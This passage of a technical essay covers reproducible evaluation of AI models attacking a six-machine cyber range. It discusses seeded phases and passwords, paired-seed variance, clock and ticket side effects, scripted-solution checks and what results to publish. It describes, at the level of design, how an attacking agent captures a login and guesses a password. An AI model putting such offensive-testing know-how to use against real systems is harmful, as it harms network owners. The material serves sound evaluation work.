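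*Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* uses the term "standardization fallacy" for trading general validity for sensitivity. The article explains that the proposed remedy is to introduce variation in a systematic, controlled way. In the six-machine range, that would mean also seeding the browsing timetable and the names of machines off the path, since doing so takes almost no effort.

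### What fixed conditions are good for

Fixed conditions let a tester compare two models on identical terms and reproduce a fault. If the file server rejects the assistant's correct password in one run, the tester needs the same password, phase and snapshot to find out why. With fresh random values, the fault might not return for weeks. After a repair, the tester can also repeat the run that failed.

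Fixing the phase is useful for debugging, but it can make comparisons between models unfair even when their settings are identical. Suppose two equally skilled models each listen for five minutes, one starting at minute 20 and the other at minute 26. Their windows don't overlap, so for two thirds of the possible phases, one model captures the login in every run and the other never does. A tester who fixed one of those phases would report 10 of 10 for one model and 0 of 10 for the other, even though they differ only in speed.

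### One set of seeds for both aims

A shared set of recorded seeds keeps the variety and still allows exact repetition. For this range, the designer could prepare ten seeds, each of which sets a phase, a password and a browsing timetable. Every model runs on all ten. If a run fails strangely, the tester repeats it with the same seed.

If the designer spaces the phases evenly, as for other scheduled jobs, each of the two models in the last example would capture the login with three or four of the ten seeds, so their counts would differ by at most one run. The designer can spread the password positions over their band in the same way, but should shuffle them so that seeds with early lookups don't always get early passwords.

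The earlier estimate of what pairing gains assumed that the generated values affect both models equally. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives a formula that covers other cases too. If each model runs once on each of $n$ seeds, their scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between their scores across seeds is $\rho$, then the difference between their average scores has variance

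$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

In Sharma's economic simulation, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Pairing the 44 runs by their 22 shared seeds gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for a policy's effect on wealth inequality. Treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

A range can do worse, because the correlation may be negative. If success depended only on the lookup, the phases were random, and the two models started listening $d$ minutes apart, the correlation would be $1 - 0.3d$ for $d$ up to 5. Sharing phases would then help only if the models started listening within 3 minutes 20 seconds of each other. If they started six minutes apart, the correlation would be −0.5 and sharing would increase the variance by half. Spacing the phases evenly avoids most of this problem.

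Runs that start from the same seed can also fall out of alignment partway through. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the cause in disease models. Most such models use one random number generator for everything, so once one simulation draws a number that the other doesn't, every later draw can serve a different purpose. The paper's solution is similar to generating each password from a seed and a label, except that each kind of decision has its own generator, which moves to a new position determined by the time step. For some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

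The simulated users need the same treatment. Suppose an attacker crashes the assistant's browser at 9:30 and the user program skips two page visits. If the program draws every choice from a single random number generator, all the assistant's later choices change. If it instead derives each choice from the seed, the user's name and the scheduled time, the 10:00 visit is the same as in every other run with that seed.

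None of this makes the language model deterministic, so *Belief-State Engine* keeps the environment seeds separate from the model's sampling seeds, and its full protocol runs each environment seed with three sampling seeds. Even with a fixed sampling seed, the model's output may vary. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* describes sending a provider the same request 50 times with the same seed, and the first three replies contained three different programs. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), repeating a test with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts on four agents, compared with 6.7% to 15.1% with a new seed.

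A small difference on shared seeds can therefore still be chance. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* audits a simulated contest in which the defender's sampling accounted for 88.9% of the variation between episodes, and two identical defenders differed by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 environment seeds. For a fixed number of runs, new seeds give a better estimate of the average success rate than repeats do, because repeats of a seed share the same environment randomness. A tester needs repeats only to separate the range's share of the variation from the model's.

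### Controls that interfere with each other

The fictional date in the table avoids several problems that setting the clocks to the real date would cause. Suppose the operators restore the snapshot a week after saving it and then set the clocks forward. The lookup job is now overdue and may start at once. If it does, and it counts its 15 minutes from its last start, its phase will be the same for every seed without the tester knowing it.

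The same clock correction can cause DHCP leases and Kerberos tickets to expire. Each machine gets its old address back because the addresses are reserved, but the users have to sign in again. Operators who need the real date should correct the clocks, wait for overdue jobs to finish, renew the leases, sign the users in and only then set the phase of the lookup.

A settling period can also undo other settings. Suppose the operators save the snapshot at 8:45 and start the run at 9:00. If one slow restore delays the start by another five minutes, a job that has been counting since the restore runs five minutes earlier relative to the attacker. That shift is as long as the listening window, so the job should start counting when the run begins.

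Settling also uses up ticket lifetime. If a later version of the range includes a stolen ticket that should expire 40 minutes into the run, a 15-minute settling period means the ticket must have 55 minutes left in the snapshot. Later extending settling to 45 minutes, perhaps to help a slow file server, would leave the attacker only 10 minutes to find and use the ticket. Changing one control is therefore a reason to recheck the others.

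### Checks before a run

The most important check is that the attack works. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation for AISI's testing package, recommends running a scripted solution through the normal scoring system before any model attempts the task. Because no model is involved, any score below perfect suggests a fault in the setup. The guide mentions that a change in Kali Linux, a system widely used for security testing, made many evaluations impossible to solve. Developers who ran their solutions automatically after each change would have noticed sooner. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a set of hacking challenges built with the same package, also includes solution scripts for this purpose.

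A range built from compatible parts may still be unsolvable. Of the 1,840 candidates that Jiang and colleagues assembled, only 62.4% passed a test with a complete attack.

Inspect Cyber also advises developers to keep privileged knowledge out of the solution script. In the six-machine range, the script should capture the assistant's login from the first workstation and guess the password from it. A script that read the password from the seed file would succeed even when the lookup job had stopped. The tester should run the script once for each of the ten seeds, on a copy of the range that no model will use, because the attack leaves log entries and login sessions behind.

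Shorter checks are enough on the copy that the model will attack:

- Every clock is within a second of the domain controller's.
- Both workstations can resolve the names of the working servers, and the DNS server has no record of the retired one.
- The lookup job is armed, with its next start at the minute that the seed specifies.
- An event from each machine reaches the monitoring server.

The last check would have caught the missing monitoring software in the Swedish experiment. It doesn't replace that team's daily calibration run, which tests the attacker as well as the network.

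A hash, a short code computed from data, can show whether a seed still produces the same range. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training automatic defenders, derives all its randomness and its log timestamps from the seed, and its automated tests compare a hash of everything an agent observes. Two runs of a real network can't match bit for bit, but their generated passwords, addresses and schedules can. If the hash of those values differs between two runs with the same seed, somebody has changed the generator.

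### The record to publish

| Item | Entry for this range |
|---|---|
| Range version | Hashes of the six snapshots and the deployment files |
| Host | Reserved processors and memory, and the number of copies running at once |
| Controls | The setting for each source, with exact values |
| Seeds | The ten seeds, the program that turns them into values, and when it applies them |
| Attacker | Model version, sampling settings, limits on time and tokens, and whether the range pauses during model calls |
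| Checks | The scripted attack's result for each seed |
| Results | The outcome for each seed, and every excluded run with the reason |
| Logs | Lookup times, when the model listened, clock offsets and disk response times |

Published comparisons often leave out much of this. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* examines five tables that compare automatic defenders. None includes all four details a reader needs to compare the numbers: which version of the defender ran, how its random choices were sampled, the definition of success and which attacker it faced.

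A seed alone isn't enough either, so the table also includes when the program applies its seeds. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) replayed old runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps, with a declared seed of 123. It first used the declared settings, then also reset the random number generator to 123 before every recorded interaction. It doesn't claim that the second method shows how the original program handled its seed.

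Publishing the seeds also gives away the passwords. The tester can publish a hash of the seed list with the results and release the list after retiring it, so readers can confirm it hasn't changed. If the range must stay private, its logs can still be public. Nyberg and colleagues couldn't share their network or their attacking program, but they released the recorded alerts, the activity logs of the attacker and the simulated users, and software that can process the saved alerts without the range.
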